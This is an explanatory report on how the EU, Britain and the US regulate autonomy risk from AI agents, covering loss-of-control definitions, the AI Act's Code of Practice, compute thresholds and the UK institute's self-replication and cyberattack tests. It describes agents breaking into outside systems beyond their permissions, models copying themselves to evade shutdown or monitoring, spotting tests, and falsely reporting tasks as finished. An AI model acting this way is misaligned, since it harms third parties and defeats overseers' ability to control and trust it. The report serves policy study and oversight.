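# Government controls on autonomous AI in the United States, Britain and the European Union, 2025 to 2026

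## What autonomy risk is, and the tools governments have against it

Government controls on autonomous AI are the laws, testing programmes and voluntary agreements that public authorities use to try to prevent serious harm by AI systems that act on their own. These controls are new. Britain has run a state institute that tests the most capable general-purpose models since 2023. The European Union's duties for developers of these models took effect in August 2025, and California's governor signed a law on them in September 2025. The controls cover several dangers, including help with weapons and cyberattacks. The danger specific to systems that act on their own is autonomy risk, the risk that an AI system acting with little supervision does serious harm that nobody intended or authorised.

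The systems in question are mostly AI agents. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent is given a goal and works towards it in steps. It searches files, writes and runs code, sends messages, checks the result and tries again, with occasional human supervision or none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, attributes the added danger to people having fewer chances to step in before a failure does damage.

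Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its monthly sales report takes so long to run, and gives it permission to read one database. The agent traces the delay to a supplier's server, finds an administrator's password in an old file, logs in to the server and changes a setting. The report now runs quickly, and nobody at either company knows about the break-in. The agent did its job well but used harmful means. It would have been misuse if an employee had told the agent to break in, because a person would have intended the harm, and an ordinary malfunction if the agent had just added up a column wrongly. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) recounts a similar incident from July 2026, when agents in an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a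 platform for sharing AI models.

Autonomy risk overlaps with misuse and ordinary error. An agent that can copy itself to new machines, for example, is dangerous whether or not a criminal is using it. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A developer can counter misuse by refusing requests, checking identities and closing accounts, but these measures don't help when a system causes harm that its user never asked for. Having a person read the output first often helps against ordinary errors, but agents are designed to act without that review.

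### Loss of control

The gravest form of autonomy risk, and the one most laws name, is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Definitions disagree on how severe the loss must be. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term only when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, while the EU's code of practice for developers does not require the loss to be permanent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares these and other definitions and proposes three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the example. The agent in the supplier's server is a deviation. A law limited to strict loss of control would not cover it, but counting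 every deviation as loss of control would invite the false alarms that the playbook warns of.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that severe cases require a system that has the necessary abilities, tends to use them against people's intentions, and operates in an environment that gives it the opportunity. Developers understand this tendency least. The environment is the easiest to change, because people decide what an agent can reach and what it may do there. For example, without the stray password, the sales-report agent would have had to stop and ask.

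Control is separate from alignment, the effort to make a system pursue the objectives its developers intend. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that people may still control a badly aligned system if the safeguards around it are good enough. Regulators can therefore ask for locks and monitoring before anyone solves alignment.

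Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies of eight properties that could lead to severe loss of control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence exists but has serious limits, not that severe loss of control is improbable. Most of the eight properties received that grade. The evidence on replication was mixed, and the evidence on situational awareness (a model's grasp of what it is and whether someone is testing it) was slightly negative. No study showed convincingly that its results would carry over to real use.

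Those studies covered systems up to mid-2025. The *International AI Safety Report*, with evidence up to December 2025, judged that systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control in its strong sense. The evidence in both cases predates the break-ins of summer 2026, when agents got into real companies' systems. Uuk and colleagues also warn that, for the most dangerous properties, a fully realistic experiment may be one that no responsible researcher would run. A government that waits for conclusive evidence could therefore find that none arrives before an accident.

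### Where a government can step in

The earliest point at which governments can intervene is training, when a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a model on thousands of chips. Training at this scale is expensive and hard to hide, which helps regulators. But nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do, so rules at this stage have to be based on the size of the training run.

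Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the public ever gets it. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) describe why the same model can be riskier there than outside. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. The model may have access to the company's own code and permission to launch training runs, and it may direct other AI systems. Internal use is substantial. The chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said that AI writes about 90% of the company's internal code. This use draws no customer complaints or testing by outside researchers, so a regulator learns only what the company chooses to disclose. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US government inspectors sit on site with live access to monitoring data.

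For autonomy risk, this stage may matter more than release, because an agent can do harm without having any customers. The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test. Whether existing law covers this stage often depends on the meaning of "deploy". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reviewed more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them the word could be read to cover more than public or commercial release. A court could still decide that it covers only those kinds of release.

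Product law has traditionally applied at release, when there is a definite version to examine and the developer has a commercial reason to cooperate. Release is also the last chance to hold back an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

After an incident, authorities have facts to work with, and they can investigate, impose fines, order changes or leave matters to the courts. These measures are of little use in the worst cases, though, because the damage may be impossible to undo or even to trace.

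### The tools

A published safety framework sets out the risks a developer tests for and what the developer will do at each level of risk. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. A framework works only if outsiders can check whether the company follows it and the company faces consequences when it doesn't.

Government experts can test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, ideally before release. They need early access, as much skill as the developer's own staff, and tests that resemble real use. Realistic tests are getting harder to design because models now regularly detect when they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do.

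An outside audit examines the model and also checks whether the company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. The auditor, which some proposals call an independent verification organisation, needs access to internal records and enough independence to publish unfavourable findings about a company that may be paying it. It also needs settled methods, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that external evaluation is still a developing field whose methods may be inconsistent at first.

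Incident reporting rules require companies to notify a public authority, within a set time, of events the law defines as serious. Their effectiveness depends on that definition, the deadline, and whether an office is responsible for reading the reports. Without such rules, the company decides whether, when and whom to notify. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a public health statistics portal, and then wrote to a general inbox.

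A duty of care requires a developer to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and leaves a court or agency to decide what was reasonable. It goes out of date more slowly than a list of required tests. But a judge needs some accepted practice to compare the developer's conduct with, and for AI agents that practice is only now forming.

Liability makes someone pay for harm after the fact, which gives companies and their insurers a reason to prevent it. But the injured party has to trace the harm to a defendant the law recognises, and Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees fundamental gaps there, especially for model developers. The main US anti-hacking statute, for example, requires proof that the attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta note that when an agent breaks in unprompted, there is no clear responsible party.

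Licensing requires a developer to get an authority's approval before training or releasing a model. The authority must be able to judge applications, and to do so quickly, or it will either approve them without real scrutiny or leave developers waiting. It also needs a threshold for who must apply, and there is little agreement on where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Only four set a limit on the number of training operations above which they would ban training outright, and the highest of those limits is a thousand times the lowest.

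Finally, an authority may have the power to stop a model by blocking its release, taking it off the market or ordering its shutdown. To use that power, it must know that the model exists, have legal grounds that will hold up in court, and act while the model is still within reach. It therefore cannot stop a secret internal model or an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Compute thresholds

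Most of these tools apply only to some models. Laws usually identify those models with a compute threshold, which covers any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, set its reporting threshold at 10^26.

For many language models a short formula gives the count:

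training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The six comes from the work done per parameter for each token: about two operations to process the token and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25

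This model's training compute is six times the European threshold but below the American one. A regulator can check the figure by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed in use, and the training time. With 25,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that, training takes about 70 days.

A model's computing total depends on what is counted. The European Commission includes computing spent on generating private training data, even data the developer throws away, and accepts estimates within 30%. It leaves out safety tests and failed experiments. It also leaves out the training of a large "parent" model from which a developer distils a smaller one, so the smaller model can inherit ability from training that its own total does not include. The total also depends on the model's design. Some models use only part of their network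 for each token, and *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two such models, counts only the parameters active for each token. If the model in the example used a tenth of its parameters at a time, its total would drop to 6 × 10^24, below the EU's line.

Training compute is a rough measure, but Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, that every alternative is worse. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, outsiders can in principle verify it without seeing trade secrets, and it rises with cost, so the burden falls on the richest firms. They recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time, which requires updating the threshold as the field advances. A fixed threshold would cover a growing number of models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI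 Model Count*, expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

A compute threshold can also miss the models that matter most. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that an ability which once took 10^26 training operations may need only 10^24 if the model does more computing each time someone uses it, and neither the EU threshold nor the old American one counted that extra computing. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used no more than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026), in the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, that figure includes the later stages of training. A rule based only on a 10^26 threshold would miss those models. Regulators also mostly have to take the developer's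 word for the number, since, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes, no existing regime has an independent technical means of checking it.

### Three starting points

The three governments approach these choices with different legal powers. The EU has a binding statute, the AI Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking it. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested many leading models but has no statutory powers, so it depends on developers agreeing to give it access. In the United States, the federal arrangements are voluntary, including an accord that the largest AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026. The binding duties come from state laws. California's is already in force, and those of New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

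## The EU's rules for the most capable models, 2024 to August 2025

The EU's rules are based on the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (Regulation 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that sorts job applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which companies build into many different products, and its duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. In that chapter, Article 55 sets extra duties for models with systemic risk, but it is short and gives little detail. In July 2025, the Commission's guidelines clarified which models the rules cover, and a voluntary code of practice set out what developers should do.

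The duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or pays someone else to develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. An American or Chinese company that offers a model in Europe has the same duties as a European one.

### How a model enters the class

A model must first count as general-purpose, which the Act defines as showing "significant generality" and being able to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Nobody can list those tasks in advance, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The rule has exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and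 a model below the threshold still qualifies if its abilities are unusually broad. The definition also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, an exemption that became contentious in 2026.

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that depend on those models.

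The Commission therefore defines the class relative to the most advanced models rather than by a fixed level of ability, so the threshold rises as those models improve. Membership also depends much more on a model's capabilities than on the danger it poses in a particular setting. A mediocre agent with broad access to a company's network could do serious damage, but that alone would not bring its developer under Article 55.

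The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, which avoids a dispute over every model. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. Because companies allocate their chips before a large training run starts, the guidelines say they should estimate the total number of operations beforehand, report it to two significant figures and explain their method. The model in the earlier worked example, at 6 × 10^25 operations, took about 70 days to train. If its developer finished the estimate on the day training began, it would have to notify the Commission at least eight weeks before training ended.

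A provider can argue that a model above the threshold does not belong in the class. It must send its arguments with the notification, and it bears the burden of proof. Useful evidence includes benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, and details of the model's design and training data. Good safeguards don't count, because the European Commission considers that the model still poses the risks they are meant to contain. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. If it accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

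The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel that advises it. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

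A model that matched the most advanced models using fewer than 10^25 operations would belong to the class by definition. The Commission, however, interprets the duty to notify as applying only when a model meets the compute threshold, so the AI Office would have to identify such a model itself.

Companies that modify someone else's model are mostly outside these rules. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, or 2 × 10^25 operations for the model in the example. This threshold keeps thousands of small firms that adapt models for their own use outside the rules. But stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model, or training it to work as an agent, can take a tiny fraction of that compute.

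### The four duties in Article 55

The first duty is to evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and the provider must document the results. The Act does not name a specific protocol.

Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from a model's development, release or use. Development matters here because autonomy risk can arise before release. But the Act does not set a level at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

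The provider must track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Reports are due "without undue delay", with no fixed number of days.

The last duty is to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The obvious purpose is to prevent theft of the model's files, but some of the same measures can also stop a model from copying itself to outside computers.

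### How the Code turns duties into steps

Independent experts appointed by the Commission spent nine months drafting the code of practice and finished in July 2025. Hill (2025) reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the process drew nearly 1,000 participants. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright cover general-purpose models generally. Its third chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), applies only to models with systemic risk and expands Article 55 into ten commitments.

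A signatory must first write a safety framework, finishing it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework must set out levels of risk, the response to each, and an estimate of when the company's models will reach the next level. The company must review the framework and its own compliance at least once a year.

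Suppose a developer is preparing a model that will work as an office agent. (The example is invented, but the steps come from the Code.) The developer first identifies the risks and writes scenarios for them, such as one in which the agent copies itself to an outside server to avoid a shutdown. The developer then gathers evidence, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

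The next step is to set tiers, which must be measurable and based on capabilities. In this example, a model in tier 1 can finish a day's office work unaided. In tier 2 it can also rent a server and copy itself there if no safeguards prevent it. In tier 3 it can do this without triggering the developer's monitoring. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current capabilities, so that there is always a higher threshold to serve as a warning.

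The tests put the model in tier 1, but it nearly completed the copying task. The Code requires a safety margin here because testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability, which may also grow after the test. The developer therefore applies its tier 2 safeguards.

Signatories promise to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The promise also covers a developer's internal use of its own model. If the risks are too high, the company must add safeguards, repeat the whole assessment and, where necessary, restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. The company itself decides whether to proceed. Unlike a licensing system, the Code does not require approval from the AI Office.

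The company sends the AI Office its reasoning in a Model Report, due by the time the model goes on the market. The report has to explain why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It must include all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that officials can see the behaviour behind a score. It also covers how the company uses the model to develop or oversee other models, and how it expects to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. This gives the AI Office some information about recursive self-improvement. A company generally has to send an updated report every six months for its most capable models.

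Outside evaluators must test the model too. They must have adequate time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. Where appropriate, they must also have access to a version with few or no safeguards. A company can go without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, the company must give independent researchers free access to study the model. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

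The Code has a large exemption for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Its developer can skip outside evaluation if the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases, and shows no other sign of greater risk. The earlier model need not have gone through the Code's process if it was on the market before the Code appeared, the developer knows it well, and there is no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The exemption is sensible for a minor update, but it allows comparison with a model that nobody assessed by the Code's standards.

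### Loss of control in the Code

Every signatory must assess four risks for each model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Samwald and colleagues describe loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The word "reliably" makes this definition broad enough to cover an agent that ignores one stop command in fifty, even if an engineer can unplug it a minute later. However, the risk counts under the Act only if it is systemic in scale.

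An appendix lists the model properties that developers should consider when they identify risks. These properties fall into the same groups as the conditions in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what its surroundings allow.

| Group | Examples most relevant to loss of control |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | operating autonomously; planning over long periods; recognising a test; evading human oversight; self-replication; automating AI research |
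| Propensities | acting against human intent; disregarding the law; resisting changes to its goals; seeking power; colluding with other AI systems |
| Affordances and context | access to tools, computing power or physical systems; the level of human oversight; weak protection against theft or escape |

The lists are broad and cover the sales-report agent well, since its break-in took computer skills, a disregard for other people's rights and a stray password. But the tiers only have to measure capabilities, and developers can choose whether to add propensities. This is a real weakness for loss of control, because two models with the same skills can pose very different risks if one regularly works around its instructions. The choice was probably practical. Testers can show that a model can copy itself by watching it do so, but it is much harder to show that it never would, especially if it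 can recognise a test.

The Code's definition of "insider threats" includes AI models alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies, and signatories must run models in isolated environments to reduce the risk of escape. They must also, at a minimum, protect models from human attackers comparable to a group of ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Many foreign intelligence services could exceed that. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model anyone can already download.

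### Incident deadlines

The Code sets fixed reporting periods in place of "without undue delay", starting when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
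| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days after that. The five-day category for cybersecurity breaches is especially useful for autonomy risk, since the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention them.

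Two gaps remain. The Code does not define a "serious" breach, so the developer first judges whether an agent's break-in counts. The reporting deadline also cannot start to run if nobody notices the incident, as happened with the sales-report agent. Samwald and colleagues try to address this by having signatories check media and police reports, research papers and social media for incidents, and make it easier for users to report them. A company does not have to report a near miss separately, but it must consider whether the near miss undermines its earlier assessment.

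### Who signed, and what signing changes

More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by the start of August 2025, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It objected that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. No major Chinese developer was on the first list.

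Refusing to sign the Code does not remove any of the duties in Article 55. Meta must meet them for any model in the class that it offers in Europe, and xAI must meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Signing changes how a company shows that it complies. According to the European Commission, a signatory can point to the Code, while a company outside it must propose other adequate means and justify them to the Commission, which will assess the argument.

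For the first year, until the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026, the AI Office would also treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Code says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the Commission could in principle find that a company had followed every measure and still breached Article 55. A signatory that departs from the Code has broken a public promise, but the Commission would need to establish a breach of the Act before fining it.

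### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dates from 8 July 2026 and moves many of the Act's deadlines. It postpones the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It leaves Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, including the 10^25 presumption, the Commission's power to change that threshold, the duty to notify and the four duties in Article 55.

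The Omnibus also makes two changes that affect developers of these models. The original Act let the Commission give a code of practice general validity across the EU through a formal legal act. The Omnibus removes that power, and the Commission now only has to publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. The European Parliament and Council explain that codes have limited legal effect and, in particular, carry no "presumption of conformity". A manufacturer gets this presumption by following an official European standard, and authorities must then assume that its product complies unless they can show otherwise.

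Under the other change, the AI Office alone now supervises both a company's general-purpose model and any AI system the company builds on it, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure, policing and the courts. This is a clear improvement for agents, because the same officials can examine the model and the tools and permissions the company has given the agent. National authorities generally still supervise an agent that another firm builds on the same model.

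### Objections and replies

Industry objected to the rules' cost and vagueness. Companies had expected about three months between the finished Code and the start of the duties, but they had only 23 days. Signatories promise "appropriate" measures and methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond accepted best practice, so a company could do everything its competitors do and still fall short.

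The reply is that a fixed list of tests would go out of date within months. The Code also accepts other methods if they work as well or better, and it lets smaller companies report in less detail. These are good answers for a developer deciding which tests to run, but they are less help to its lawyers in judging when it has run enough.

Whether the cost is reasonable depends on the company. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting said they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. They expected the 10^25 threshold to cover far more models within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it, add measures based on capability, or make it quick and easy to contest. A Model Report is a minor expense for a company that can afford 25,000 chips for ten weeks, but it may not be for a mid-sized firm that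 crosses the same threshold in 2028 with a model well behind the frontier. The public would also gain little from that firm's report.

Meta's charge that the Code exceeds the Act has some basis. Article 55, for example, requires adversarial testing but does not require outside testers. Still, the Code is voluntary, and a company that considers outside evaluation unnecessary can decline to sign and defend its own methods, as Meta did.

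Civil-society critics objected that developers judge themselves. The developer writes the scenarios, sets the tiers, runs many of the tests, chooses the outside evaluators and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, while competitors prepare to release their own models. Critics also wanted a longer list of mandatory risks. Early drafts included infringement of fundamental rights, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes, but the final version requires companies to consider such risks and decide for themselves whether they are systemic.

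Defenders of the Code can answer that some self-assessment is unavoidable, since nobody outside the company knows the model as well. The company also has to put its reasoning in writing, and outsiders test the model. The AI Office sees the results without commercial redactions and can challenge them, but this safeguard depends on the office's ability to use it. The company can also wait until the day of release to send its Model Report, or up to 15 business days longer if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. Officials who find a mistake will therefore usually find it when the model is already in use.

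The drafters doubted that the office was ready. In the statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, they called for 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit and a separate channel for whistleblowers. They also said that no one there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. They wanted the office to recruit as Britain's AI Security Institute had. The institute had no regulation to enforce, but it had hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by seeking them out, paying well above normal government rates and making offers quickly.

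## Britain's testing institute and its work without statutory powers, 2023 to 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the government set up in 2023 under the technology investor Ian Hogarth. That November, when Britain hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, DSIT described recent advances in AI as rapid and unpredictable, and AI as an opportunity the government was determined to seize. The institute's job was to find out what the most advanced models could do and tell ministers. It had no power over the companies that made them, and still has none.

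On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. AI Now, a research group critical of the large AI companies, objected to the institute's new partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It saw the government turning towards military and national security uses of models that have serious security weaknesses.

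All of Kyle's examples involve people misusing AI, but the institute continued to work on autonomy risk. It published its main test of self-replication two months later, and when the minister described its work to Parliament that October, the list of serious risks included autonomous systems (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The new name changed how ministers justified the institute and brought in more work on crime and defence, but it made little visible difference to the tests for autonomy risk.

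### People and money

By mid-2026 AISI had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. Its senior scientists had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In October 2026 the government announced a package of AI measures in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the package includes another £120 million for the institute. That is nearly twice its existing annual budget.

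Some of the money for the institute's research comes from companies whose models it tests. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that OpenAI pledged about £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project, a grant programme for outside researchers, and that Microsoft also contributed. OpenAI's share is about a fifth of the programme's £27 million. The grants do not pay for the institute's testing, and there is no sign that they have softened its results. But the institute is the closest thing Britain has to a regulator of these models, and a regulator that took money from a company it supervised would face questions about its independence.

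### How the institute gets access

AISI has announced voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards in May 2026. A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do, and normally neither can enforce it in court. The institute can test open-weight models without an agreement, since anyone can download them. In July 2026 it examined the Chinese model Kimi K3 with CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results.

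The institute can begin testing a model before it is finished, and continues testing after release. In November 2025, for example, the institute reported on a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Developers sometimes also provide versions with the safeguards switched off, so that testers can measure abilities the safeguards would otherwise hide.

British law sets no minimum period for this testing. The EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for outside evaluators, but the institute gets whatever time the developer allows. That matters more as the tests get longer. In the newest test, one model's attempts took a median of almost 43 hours each, and the testers then had to work out what the model had done.

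For its first two years the institute shared its results mainly within government and with the companies, as it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Exceptions included tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model that it ran with its American counterpart in late 2024. The December 2025 trends report pooled results from more than 30 systems and mostly left the models unnamed. In 2026 the institute published many more results for named models. It withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks because they could help an attacker.

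*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute's testing before release has uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. The institute can report serious findings to the developer, ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on cyberattacks. But it cannot delay a release or require a repair. The developer decides how to respond, and does not have to explain why if it disagrees with a finding. It often has good reason to act, because a weakness in its safeguards is also a commercial problem.

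### Early tests of self-replication

The institute's most direct measure of autonomy risk is *RepliBench*, a set of tests it published in April 2025. The researchers identified four abilities an AI agent would need to spread across the internet without human help: getting hold of its own model files, obtaining money or computing power, installing itself on new machines, and continuing to run there without people regaining control. They divided these abilities into 20 families of tasks, with 86 tasks in all. In one, the agent has to open a cloud computing account. In another, it has to copy itself across a network so that the copy can do the same. The tests ran in a closed environment, with simulated banks and cloud companies where possible.

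The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. The measure is generous, though. It is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, that chance is:

1 − (1 − p)^10

A model that succeeds on 7% of its attempts therefore scores about 52%. How worrying that is depends on the task. An agent can keep trying to open an account until it succeeds, but one failed attempt to steal its own files might alert the company's security staff.

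Models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency. They could not fool a simple identity check with a forged photograph, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running. Some detected that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, while others reported finishing tasks they had not started.

A model that fails any necessary step in the institute's tests probably cannot replicate itself, assuming it was trying to pass. Passing every step separately is weaker evidence that it can, because the model may still fail when it has to do the steps in sequence, in the real world, while people are trying to stop it.

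AISI published later results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 had succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They still had more trouble with the later stages of replication than with getting money and computing power. AISI had not seen any model try to copy itself, or deliberately underperform in a test, without being prompted.

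Models also improved at software tasks. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed tasks that take a human expert an hour, but by mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time. In the institute's simulated computer networks, which require a long chain of successful steps, models still rarely got beyond the first stage.

### Task length and cyberattacks in 2026

Models soon succeeded against those networks. The institute tracks this kind of progress partly through task length. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, explains the method. Researchers first establish how long each cybersecurity task takes a human expert, by timing experts on over a third of the tasks and using expert estimates for the rest. They then work out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes, which is the time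 a human expert would need, not the time the model worked.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The difference is larger than it sounds:

growth in a year = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

The length grows 2.8 times in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.9 times if it doubles every 4.7 months. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Results on software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months.

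Two models then did so well on the institute's hardest tasks that it could not tell where their limits lay. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. The institute had also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Without that limit, models succeeded so often that the calculation no longer worked.

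The simulated networks, called cyber ranges, are a better test of whether a model can sustain a long operation. The first, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small company with weak defences. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. A newer version of the model soon finished it in six of ten attempts and completed a second range that no model had solved before.

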